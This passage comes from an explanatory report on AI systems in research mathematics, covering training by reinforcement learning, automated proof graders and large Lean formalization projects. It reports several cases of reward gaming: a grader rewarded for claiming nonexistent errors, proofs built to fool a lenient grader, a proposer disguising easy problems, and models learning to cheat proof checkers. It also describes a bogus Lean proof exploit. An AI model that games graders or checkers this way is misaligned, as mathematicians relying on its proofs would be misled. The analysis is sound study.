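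However, simply trying polynomials would probably not have worked. Tao (2026) calculated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the Jacobian determinant of a typical map of this size could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must vanish. The map consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, each with 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao considered it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. Whatever method Claude used must have narrowed the search a great deal.

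### Explaining the counterexample afterwards

Mathew told Roytburg that one could check the counterexample but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao published one two days after the announcement. The full post on his blog, What's new, builds the map from the multiplication of polynomials. The cubic t³ − t, for instance, is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways:

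t(t² − 1) = (t − 1)(t² + t) = (t + 1)(t² − t)

Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs of polynomials to the same cubic. Doubling the first factor and halving the second leaves the product unchanged, but Tao removes such trivial variations with a condition that also prevents the two factors from sharing a root. A small change to the pair then moves the roots only slightly, so it is still clear which root of the cubic belongs to the linear factor. This makes the map invertible near any point, even though it is three-to-one overall.

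Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one behaves as a counterexample must, but it involves too many dimensions, because the two polynomials have five coefficients between them. Tao's condition removes one degree of freedom, and fixing one coefficient of the cubic removes another, which leaves three. The remaining set of pairs looks complicated, but for the right choice of coefficient, a polynomial change of variables turns it into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao calls this a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. In the new variables, multiplication becomes essentially Alpöge's map.

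In his explanation, Tao splits the problem into three goals: the map must be locally reversible, must not be reversible as a whole, and must start from ordinary space. He writes that the advantage is that "we can build towards each of them separately". Each goal would make a respectable exercise for a strong student, but Tao chose them when he already had the finished map.

Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, found an even more elementary route. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) writes that it was not at all clear to him how Alpöge had found the example, so he looked for a way to reach it without AI. He starts with x + x²y + x³z as one of the three outputs. This polynomial is x times another nonconstant polynomial, and no output of a reversible polynomial map can be factored that way. Any polynomial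 map that has it as an output and has a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant is therefore a counterexample.

Van den Essen then assumes that the other two outputs contain z only to the first power, and takes the simplest option at each choice. This leaves one unknown, λ, which satisfies 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. The solution is λ = −2/3, which gives a map equivalent to Alpöge's. An undergraduate could do the algebra. But the starting point came from a former student's remark about the last output of Alpöge's map, and there was no guarantee beforehand that the simplest choices would work.

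The short answer also led to more research. Gao reports that Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples a day after the announcement, and Gao found new kinds in higher dimensions. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) uses Alpöge's map to refute a related conjecture.

### Blueprints and who writes them

Mathematicians already divide long proofs into small problems when they translate them into Lean. They often begin with a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that lists the definitions and lemmas a proof needs and shows which depend on which. Lean lets users state a lemma and leave its proof blank, so one person can derive the theorem from the lemmas while others are still proving them. In late 2023, Tao and a group of volunteers used a blueprint to translate a new combinatorics proof into Lean in about three weeks. Quanta Magazine's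 *How Terry Tao became an evangelist for AI in math* (2026) explains that because Lean checks the proof, contributors can be confident that every piece is correct when they reassemble the whole.

AI agents can replace the volunteers. An agent can work on one lemma without understanding the rest of the proof, and Lean accepts or rejects each attempt. These are the favourable conditions in the arithmetic above, with reliable checking and as many attempts as the budget allows.

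Someone still has to write the blueprint. For a known theorem, the published proof already contains most of the splitting, although turning it into a blueprint takes skill. Jiang and colleagues note that a large project requires coordinating definitions and intermediate results across many files. A slightly wrong definition can make a later lemma false, and the agent working on that lemma may not be able to find the error. People also do the splitting when mathematicians take test questions from their own papers, as in First Proof, because the person who chose the lemma knew that it was true and useful.

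For an open problem, the blueprint is a guess. Suppose that a plan has a 10% chance of being sound and that agents can complete a sound plan 90% of the time. The chance of a proof is then 9%. Agents that completed every sound plan would raise it only to 10%, while a planner whose plans were sound half the time would raise it to 45% with the original agents. A failed attempt can still help, since an agent that disproves a lemma shows the planner what to change.

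People and agents have begun to share the planning. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which the researcher supplies a question, the available tools and any earlier work. The agent asks for clarification and drafts a plan, which the researcher approves or sends back. The agent then works alone, in one case for more than 20 hours, while the researcher checks in occasionally and adjusts the priorities. Zimmer and colleagues keep the researcher involved because research rarely has a fixed objective at the start, and someone has to decide when to reformulate a conjecture. The agent does some of the work of splitting the problem into pieces, and the researcher judges whether those pieces are worth solving.

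## How can an AI system be trained on problems nobody has solved?

During training, developers can score an AI system's attempt at a contest problem by comparing it with a known answer. An open problem has no known answer, so unclear rewards, which Daniel Litt lists as an obstacle, could be a serious barrier to training AI for research.

### Learning from trial and error

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute reliably, for instance by checking whether a final answer matches the known one.

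A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts with one another. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

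If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for how often a group is useful, meaning that it contains both successes and failures. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

For a hard problem, the chance that the model can learn from a group of attempts is almost the same as the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. With 64 attempts per group, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%, if the model succeeds 10% of the time, but only about 6% if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. At one success in a million attempts, it would take more than 15,000 groups on average to get one the model could learn from.

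*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems on which nearly every attempt fails. It addresses them by supplying the opening part of a known solution and letting the model finish it. This cannot work for an open problem, which has no known solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead uses a planned sequence of training problems to bring harder ones within reach. A model could in principle progress this way from solved problems to open ones.

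Problems that are too easy are just as useless, because when every attempt in a group succeeds, there are also no differences to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the range of useful problems therefore shrinks as a model improves. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train a version of the Nemotron model for olympiads, kept only the 9,597 problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts.

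### Why contests are easier to train on

Contests provide plenty of problems suitable for training. *MathNet* (Alshammari, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 30,676 olympiad-level problems with expert solutions, collected from the official booklets of 47 countries. A model can attempt such a problem quickly, and a program can check the answer immediately if it is a number.

*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) gathers 14,056 research problems from 1,233 sources, so such problems are not especially rare. But many have no known answer, and attempts can take much longer than they do for competition problems. If one serious attempt takes an agent 20 hours, a group of 64 attempts takes 1,280 hours of total running time, and all 64 may fail.

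It is also hard to tell which parts of a research attempt deserve credit. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that GRPO, when it rewards only the outcome, gives every word of an attempt the same advantage. If an attempt contains an excellent definition but also a fatal mistake on the last page, training discourages both. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, adds that it is difficult even to say whether a partial result is meaningful.

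Some contributions would score nothing at first. Frey's argument linking Fermat's equation to elliptic curves was incomplete in 1984, so a proof checker would have rejected it. Its full value became clear only when Wiles completed his proof a decade later. A training method that waited for that result would have to keep a record of Frey's argument for ten years and then calculate how much credit to give it.

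### Proof checkers as judges

A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof without an answer key, even if nobody has proved the statement before. An open problem can therefore have a verifiable reward if someone can state it in Lean.

Google DeepMind used this approach for AlphaProof, which solved three of the four problems that earned the company a silver-medal score in 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. AlphaProof first learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in mathlib. It then needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, a process called autoformalization.

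The translations did not have to be faithful. A mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, and AlphaProof could learn by trying to prove or disprove it. The system chose each step using a neural network and a search through possible continuations, much as a chess program does. Lean checked the results, and the network learned from both proofs and disproofs. This stage used about as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

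With up to 500 chip-days per problem, AlphaProof solved 56% of a set of past problems from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. Later systems overtook it. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Another system, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning proofs about the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions.

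Checking research proofs has also become much faster. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would need 132,800 hours to translate a 166-page OpenAI paper into Lean. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used many agents at once and the estimate relies on a guess that research takes 20 times as much effort to translate as an undergraduate textbook of the same length. Even so, the time saved is large enough to make Lean a practical way to check some long research proofs.

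### Inventing problems to learn from

When AlphaProof could not solve a problem by searching, it generated variants, including simpler and more general versions, and trained on those. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

Variants can help with problems like the last one of the 2026 IMO, which is about sequences in which each new term must share a factor with every earlier one. If the sequence starts from 7, every later term must be a multiple of 7, so the terms are 7, 14, 21, 28 and so on, and the repeating pattern is obvious. Starting from a product of two primes is harder, but still easier than the full problem. A system that solves these cases may learn something useful for the general one, and the checker can reward it for each case it solves.

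Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past IMO problems, excluding geometry. It solved 44% with 12 chip-hours of search per problem and 58% with 500 chip-days of training on variants of each problem, which is 1,000 times as much chip time. With that training, it solved 76% of the number theory problems but only 20% of the combinatorics problems.

A more ambitious system could invent conjectures from scratch, with a proposer that generates statements and a prover that tries to prove them. The proposer could earn a reward when the prover succeeded on only some attempts, which would keep the problems at a useful difficulty. But the proposer could also earn that reward by disguising easy facts with complicated algebra. The system would then produce endless practice problems of no interest to mathematicians. Jiang and colleagues still list generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities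 for the field.

### Models that grade proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. Checking only the final answer is not enough, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and many problems require a proof and have no numerical answer. People can grade proofs, but *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of model-written proofs graded by people, describes such data as expensive to create.

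In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs. Experts scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had fatal flaws. The model's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

The grader could still be rewarded for correctly giving a bad proof 0 while reporting errors that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and made the grader's reward depend on that check too. The second model's average quality rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores remained as accurate as before. Because these ratings came from the same model used in training, the grader may partly have learned to write reports that the second model rates highly.

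A proof-writing model was then trained using the grader's scores. About three-quarters of its reward depended on the proof and the rest on how accurately it assessed its own work, so it earned more reward by admitting a gap than by hiding it. As the proofs became harder to grade, the system produced new training labels by comparing many gradings of each proof. In the last two rounds, it did this without human graders.

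The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked its proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* later used much the same reward but dropped the self-assessment part.

Automatic grading is riskier on harder problems. Suppose a model proves a difficult statement once in 1,000 attempts, and the grader accepts every correct proof but also 5% of wrong ones. The grader would then accept about 50 wrong proofs along with the correct one, and training would mostly teach the model to write wrong proofs that the grader accepts. The same grader would do little harm on a problem that the model solves half the time, because about 95% of the accepted proofs would be correct. *VeriGate* warns more generally about training a model too hard to maximize an imperfect learned score.

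### How reliable are automated graders?

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested graders on contest and research proofs. They wanted a grader that would reject as many wrong proofs as possible before people had to read them, but would rarely discard a correct one, because correct proofs of hard problems are valuable.

The OSVerify system divides a proof into parts and asks a model to look for possible errors in each part and in the whole. A second model then judges several times whether each suspected error is real and serious. This works better than asking for a verdict on the whole proof because it is easier to confirm a particular error than to find one.

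The table shows the percentage of wrong proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. The research proofs are solutions to First Proof problems.

| Method | Putnam proofs | Research proofs |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole proof | 0% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 verdicts | 38% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 58% |
| OSVerify after extra training | 90% | 62% |

The zeros mean that a single verdict could not stay within the 5% limit. Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, so stronger models might do better. But they chose the rejection cut-off using the same proofs they reported results on, which makes the figures somewhat flattering.

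Even the best method in the table accepted 38% of the wrong research proofs. If one candidate proof in 100 were correct, mathematicians using that method would have to read about 40 proofs to find each correct one. With voting they would have to read about 68.

Nie and colleagues also tried OSVerify with stronger models on new research. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked on major problems, and OpenAI's own models had missed those mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after correction. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 50 years. Other AI systems had found no errors in the draft in 12 rounds of review.

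Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, describes a manuscript in which OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

OSVerify has also been used in place of a proof checker during problem solving. It helped a proof-writing agent prove three open statements in relative Langlands duality, part of the Langlands programme, and experts confirmed the proofs. These case studies show that a proof can pass many AI reviews and still be wrong. But they all come from the tool's developers, who chose where to apply it, and successes alone cannot show how often it raises false alarms or misses errors.

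### Answers that a program can score

Some open problems require finding an object, such as a large set or an efficient arrangement, and a program can measure how good each candidate is. A cap set, for example, is a set of points with no three in a line, in a grid that has three positions in each direction and wraps around at the edges. If the best set so far has 490 points, one with 491 is an improvement even if nobody knows the maximum. The system can therefore make progress without solving the problem completely.

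*AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) reviews several systems of this kind. FunSearch prompts a language model to write programs that construct cap sets, keeps a varied pool of these programs, and prompts the model to improve them. It found larger cap sets than any known before. The language model does not change, so FunSearch searches for answers without training the model. AlphaEvolve extended the method to larger programs and improved on known results for several problems, including how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions.

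For other problems, a program can reliably check a solution but cannot score partial progress. One example is the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, which is that a fixed set of moves can always reduce certain descriptions of the group with only one element to the most obvious description. A program can easily check a series of moves, but *The Two-Hump Problem* (2026) notes that a solution may take hundreds of them, each of which must be right. According to Ju and Dong, an agent trained on cases of varying difficulty found two reductions that standard search methods had missed. The conjecture covers every such description, so individual successes cannot prove it.

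Ju and Dong conclude that systems like FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depend on a well-defined score. These systems are good at finding particular objects, but they do not develop the concepts that connect different areas of mathematics.

### What laboratories have disclosed

*Nothing from Something* (2026) notes that companies have published little about how they trained their strongest mathematical systems, and looks for clues in open theorem provers. It adds that models now produce and supervise some of their own training data.

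Members of the OpenAI team behind the 2025 gold-medal model told Scientific American that they used reinforcement learning and, towards the end, let the model work for hours before answering. They also said that proofs are not trivial to evaluate. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* adds that the team used general methods rather than ones specific to mathematics, and that the model answered that it could not solve the hardest problem.

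In early 2026, OpenAI said that rigour was a primary focus in training a newer model, which solved more of the First Proof problems as its training continued. In August, Anthropic described a possible side effect of training, after Claude found a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude was at first sceptical of the finding, possibly because its training had included so much about the difficulty of open problems and the limitations of AI. It reached the result after some encouraging prompts.

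These accounts do not show how much the systems that produced the proofs of autumn 2026 learned from proof checkers, model graders or problems they had invented.

### Was the lack of answers a real barrier?

The lack of known answers did not stop AI systems from solving many open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. One reason is that training requires frequent successes, while solving an open problem requires only one, as long as someone or something can recognise it. At a success rate of 0.1%, most groups of 64 attempts contain no correct proof, so a model learns nothing from them. But 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one.

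A model can also learn from solved problems and apply the same skills to open ones, as human students do. It can even learn from unsuccessful work. *ResearchMath-14K* trained models on some of a stronger model's 220,000 attempts at research-level problems, without checking whether the attempts were correct. This improved the models' results on graduate- and research-level tests. They may have learned useful ways of approaching a problem even from attempts that failed. But this does not explain how the strongest model could improve further, because it has no stronger model to imitate.

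The barrier remains for work that has no reliable judge. Hubert and colleagues wrote in 2025 that contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas theory building continually adds new ones. They described giving AI mathematical taste as an open research question. Training with proof checkers has since rewarded proofs of very hard statements, but a correct proof of a statement nobody needed earns the same reward.

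## How much research mathematics can a proof checker express?

Lean can check a proof only after someone has stated the theorem in Lean, and the statement needs a definition of every object it mentions. Most of these definitions come from the library mathlib. If a field's basic objects are missing from mathlib, an AI system has to define them before it can state a theorem in that field, and someone has to check that the definitions are right.

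### A definition and a theorem in Lean

The 1959 IMO problem about the fraction (21n+4)/(14n+3) makes a short example. This code defines "in lowest terms" and then proves that the fraction always is:

```lean
import Mathlib

def LowestTerms (a b : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ a → d ∣ b → d = 1

theorem imo_1959 (n : ℕ) : LowestTerms (21 * n + 4) (14 * n + 3) := by
  intro d h1 h2
  have h3 : d ∣ 2 * (21 * n + 4) := h1.mul_left 2
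  have h4 : d ∣ 3 * (14 * n + 3) := h2.mul_left 3
  have h5 : 3 * (14 * n + 3) = 2 * (21 * n + 4) + 1 := by ring
  rw [h5] at h4
  exact Nat.dvd_one.mp ((Nat.dvd_add_right h3).mp h4)
```

The first line loads mathlib. The definition takes two natural numbers, a and b, and produces a proposition: for every natural number d, if d divides a and d divides b, then d is 1. (ℕ stands for the natural numbers, ∀ for "for every", ∣ for "divides" and → for "implies".)

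The line beginning with "theorem" names the result and states it for every n. The rest is the proof. The "intro" line takes any d and assumes that it divides both 21n+4 (h1) and 14n+3 (h2). It follows that d divides twice the first number (h3) and three times the second (h4). The next line, h5, is the identity behind the one-line solution, and "ring" tells Lean to check it by algebra. The "rw" line uses h5 to rewrite h4 as the statement that d divides 2(21n+4) + 1. Since d also divides 2(21n+4), it must divide 1, and the last line concludes that d is 1.

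Without the definition, Lean would report an error in the theorem's statement, however good the proof was. This definition would be easy to supply, because mathlib already has the same idea under the name Nat.Coprime. Defining an object from current research can take months.

### What mathlib contains

Volunteers build mathlib by proposing additions, which other contributors review. They want each theorem proved once, in its general form, with explanations for human readers. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 8,312 files in the library in September 2026. AcademicJobs put the number of theorems at 267,000 in spring 2026, and a comparison that Anthropic published implies a little over two million lines of code.

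Review limits how fast the library grows. In mid-2026, more than 2,600 proposed additions were open. Writing the definitions can also be slow. Buzzard reports in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that he and several colleagues spent most of 2025 defining one space of automorphic forms, a kind of highly symmetric function, and proving that the space is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this result since the 1960s, and Buzzard's project could have assumed it, but he wanted the objects in the proof to be in mathlib.

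There seems to be no study that measures how much of research mathematics mathlib covers. Broadly, it has most of an undergraduate degree and a good deal of graduate algebra, topology and measure theory, and is much thinner in specialist areas. One rough measure is how much extra code people need just to state a well-known theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives figures for two:

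| Theorem or conjecture | Field | Extra Lean code needed to state it |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Number theory | None |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Group theory | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | Algebraic geometry | Over 10,000 lines |

The Hodge conjecture requires many additions to mathlib, which lacks, among other things, the cycle class map, which connects shapes defined by equations with the topology of the space around them. The classification of finite simple groups includes 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups, that fit into no infinite family. In November 2026, mathlib still lacked most of them.

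A theorem can be easy to state in a proof checker even when its proof uses many objects that the checker's library does not yet define. In August 2026, Fermat's Last Theorem could be stated in mathlib, but the library had no modular curves with their Jacobians, Hecke algebras, Néron models or Tate curves, all of which the classical proof uses.

A theorem can be stated in Lean before anyone can prove it there. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (Van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups using an axiom that makes every proposition true, which allowed Van Doorn to leave out proofs. The axiom could also be used to prove that 1 = 2, but it is harmless in a project that aims only to write a statement down.

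### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Autoformalization began with single statements, like the contest problems that Google DeepMind translated to train AlphaProof. By 2026 it could handle whole research proofs. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher with a group at Columbia University, set out to see how far Claude could get in formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard had been leading a project on the same theorem since 2024, with £1 million in funding over five years, and had promised only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s.

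The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Peng then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform his group had developed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind it, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, much like a blueprint.

Dozens of agents worked in parallel from August 7 to August 17. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem in Lean, but no other Lean code and no mathematics. Peng sometimes set priorities, with instructions like "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority." The agents often overestimated how long their work would take. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur about elliptic curves would take one to three weeks, but they finished the part they needed that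 evening.

Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. But on the last day, an agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it was true, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a specific case.

The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many as mathlib. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words or parts of words). Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, so the team then recompiled everything outside the platform. A second checker, written independently of Lean's own, also accepted the proof.

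Buzzard also compiled the code, on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he explains that the main argument works only for prime exponents of at least 17, and that an earlier Lean proof covers the smaller ones. He had already been 99.9% sure the theorem was correct, so to him the result was almost no news mathematically. He thought it mattered because AI had formalized thousands of pages of literature in eleven days.

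Smaller formalization projects no longer need a laboratory's resources. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every such building block belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of the 26 sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

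Others had started formalizing the classification before the company Axiom Math finished it. 韩 (Han, 2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalize four major theorems on the way to the classification between January and August 2026. One of them, the theorem that every finite group of odd order can be built from cyclic groups, had taken 15 people six years to formalize in an earlier project. The Tsinghua team's code ran to 994,000 lines, but the full classification was still far from formalized.

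Axiom announced the complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups on October 26. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The resulting proof is about 43.1 million lines long. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books and shows the plan Axiom gave the agents at the start.

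The work exposed many errors in the literature. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), John Walter's 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for PSL₂(49), a simple group with 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, on a fix that required a new theorem.

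The classification itself still holds. Mathematicians had found a large gap in it once before and filled it with a proof of more than 1,200 pages, published in 2004, two decades after the classification was first announced as complete. The agents found another problem in this heavily used work, which is good evidence that formalization can improve the literature as well as confirm it.

### Did the new code join mathlib?

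Almost none of this code is ready for mathlib. When Anthropic asked Claude what would keep its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem out, Claude listed many problems. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of another, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team updated Lean and mathlib, about a quarter of the proof files had to change. The published code has no comments. Nobody understands all 13 million lines, and mathlib requires contributors to understand everything they submit, including anything an AI wrote.

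Many of the theorems are also too narrow to be useful elsewhere. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used pairs of AI agents to compare parts of the code with the original papers. One agent made the comparison and the other challenged it. Asher found no mathematical errors, but some results covered only the special elliptic curves that the proof needs, so someone who wanted Ribet's theorem in general would have to prove it again.

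*Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026) uses the sphere-packing proofs to distinguish verifying a proof from "canonising" it. The same distinction explains why Buzzard's project continues. He is still adding general definitions to mathlib and wants to produce a document that lets people explore a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He thinks Anthropic is unlikely to do either.

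Claude suggested that people could use its code as a reference while writing proper library versions of the missing objects. Another possibility is to build a separate library with AI, such as Tau Ceti, which contains Axiom's statement of the classification. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn that a rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. They support large-scale formalization if people coordinate the work and do it well.

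### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives the example of a two-line Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It expresses the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts this definition, but the claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anthropic's version adds the condition that a, b and c are greater than 0.

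Nobody could prove Buzzard's version, so anyone who tried would soon find the mistake. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the example had required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no n would qualify and the statement would be trivially true.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard estimates that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers released with Lean code in October 2026 have code that does not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

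For theorems that rely on new definitions, somebody has to read the definitions too. Seventeen days after Axiom's announcement, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. His view is reasonable for some errors. If the code defined the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition loose enough to let in groups that do not belong would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not expose the mistake.

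Fermat's Last Theorem is safer in this respect because its statement uses only whole numbers, powers and addition. A strange definition of a modular curve in the proof cannot change what the theorem means.

AI can help compare formal statements with the originals. Jiang and colleagues describe FormalAlign, a model that scores how well the two match, but they caution that a good score does not prove that the two mean the same thing.

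### Bugs in Lean, and a bet

Lean itself can also be wrong. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Lean would accept a bogus proof only a few lines long. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a piece of text. For a request for one byte at an enormously high position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement.

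This bug was outside the kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final check. The bogus proof also depended on an extra axiom, that the compiled program can be trusted, which users could see by listing the proof's axioms in Lean. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, so this trick could not have produced it. Lean's developers fixed the problem completely within five days.

The kernel has also had bugs. One made it possible to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

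In September 2026, two specialists in formal verification bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone would publish an AI-generated Lean proof with a flaw that took at least 48 hours to find. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine the proof, and it must pass Comparator, a tool that checks that the theorem and its axioms match a trusted reference.

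The specialist betting that this will happen argues that models trained by trial and error regularly learn to cheat, and that developers increasingly use Lean for such training. The other, who reviews code for mathlib's developers, also expects more bugs, but thinks a trick that gets past one check usually fails another. The fake Collatz disproof, for instance, produces an error if someone writes out its faulty definition as ordinary Lean code. He worries more about tricks buried in enormous programs, and admits that he gives little attention to misleading statements. The stake is small, and the two agree on the main practical point, that people should treat new definitions with as much suspicion as new axioms.

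### What missing coverage still costs

Gaps in mathlib no longer keep AI systems from formalizing most of a proof, because agents can build the missing objects as they go. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists theorems that include the four-colour theorem, the result that a sphere can be turned inside out, and a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. This range makes it hard to argue that whole fields are out of reach.

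The larger burden is now on human attention. To trust a result, someone has to read the formal statement and every definition it relies on, compile the code in isolation in case it is harmful, check the list of axioms and preferably run a second checker. Computers can do nearly all of this except the reading. For the classification, a person has to read about 5,600 of the 43.1 million lines. An expert who checked 200 lines a day would need 28 working days, which is longer than the agents took to produce the whole proof.

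Mathlib's coverage still matters here. Comparator could confirm the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem automatically because mathlib had a version that people had already checked. Once experts have reviewed a definition of the sporadic groups, mathematicians can use it in every later theorem about them without another month of review.

Delays in formalizing proofs can already hold up research results. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes equations now use Lean proofs to establish priority before writing a readable paper, and that one of them, Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

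Theory building is harder to check in this way. When a mathematician or an AI system introduces a new concept, there is no established definition to compare the code with. Lean can check theorems about the concept, but other mathematicians have to decide whether the definition captures the idea that motivated it.

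## How well do AI systems solve research problems that people give them?

To measure how well AI systems solve research problems, someone has to find problems whose solutions are not online, have experts mark the answers, and report the failures along with the successes. A group of mathematicians set up First Proof to do this, and it ran three rounds of tests in 2026. OpenAI meanwhile tried its models on thousands of open problems and published the successes.

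### First Proof's trial run in February

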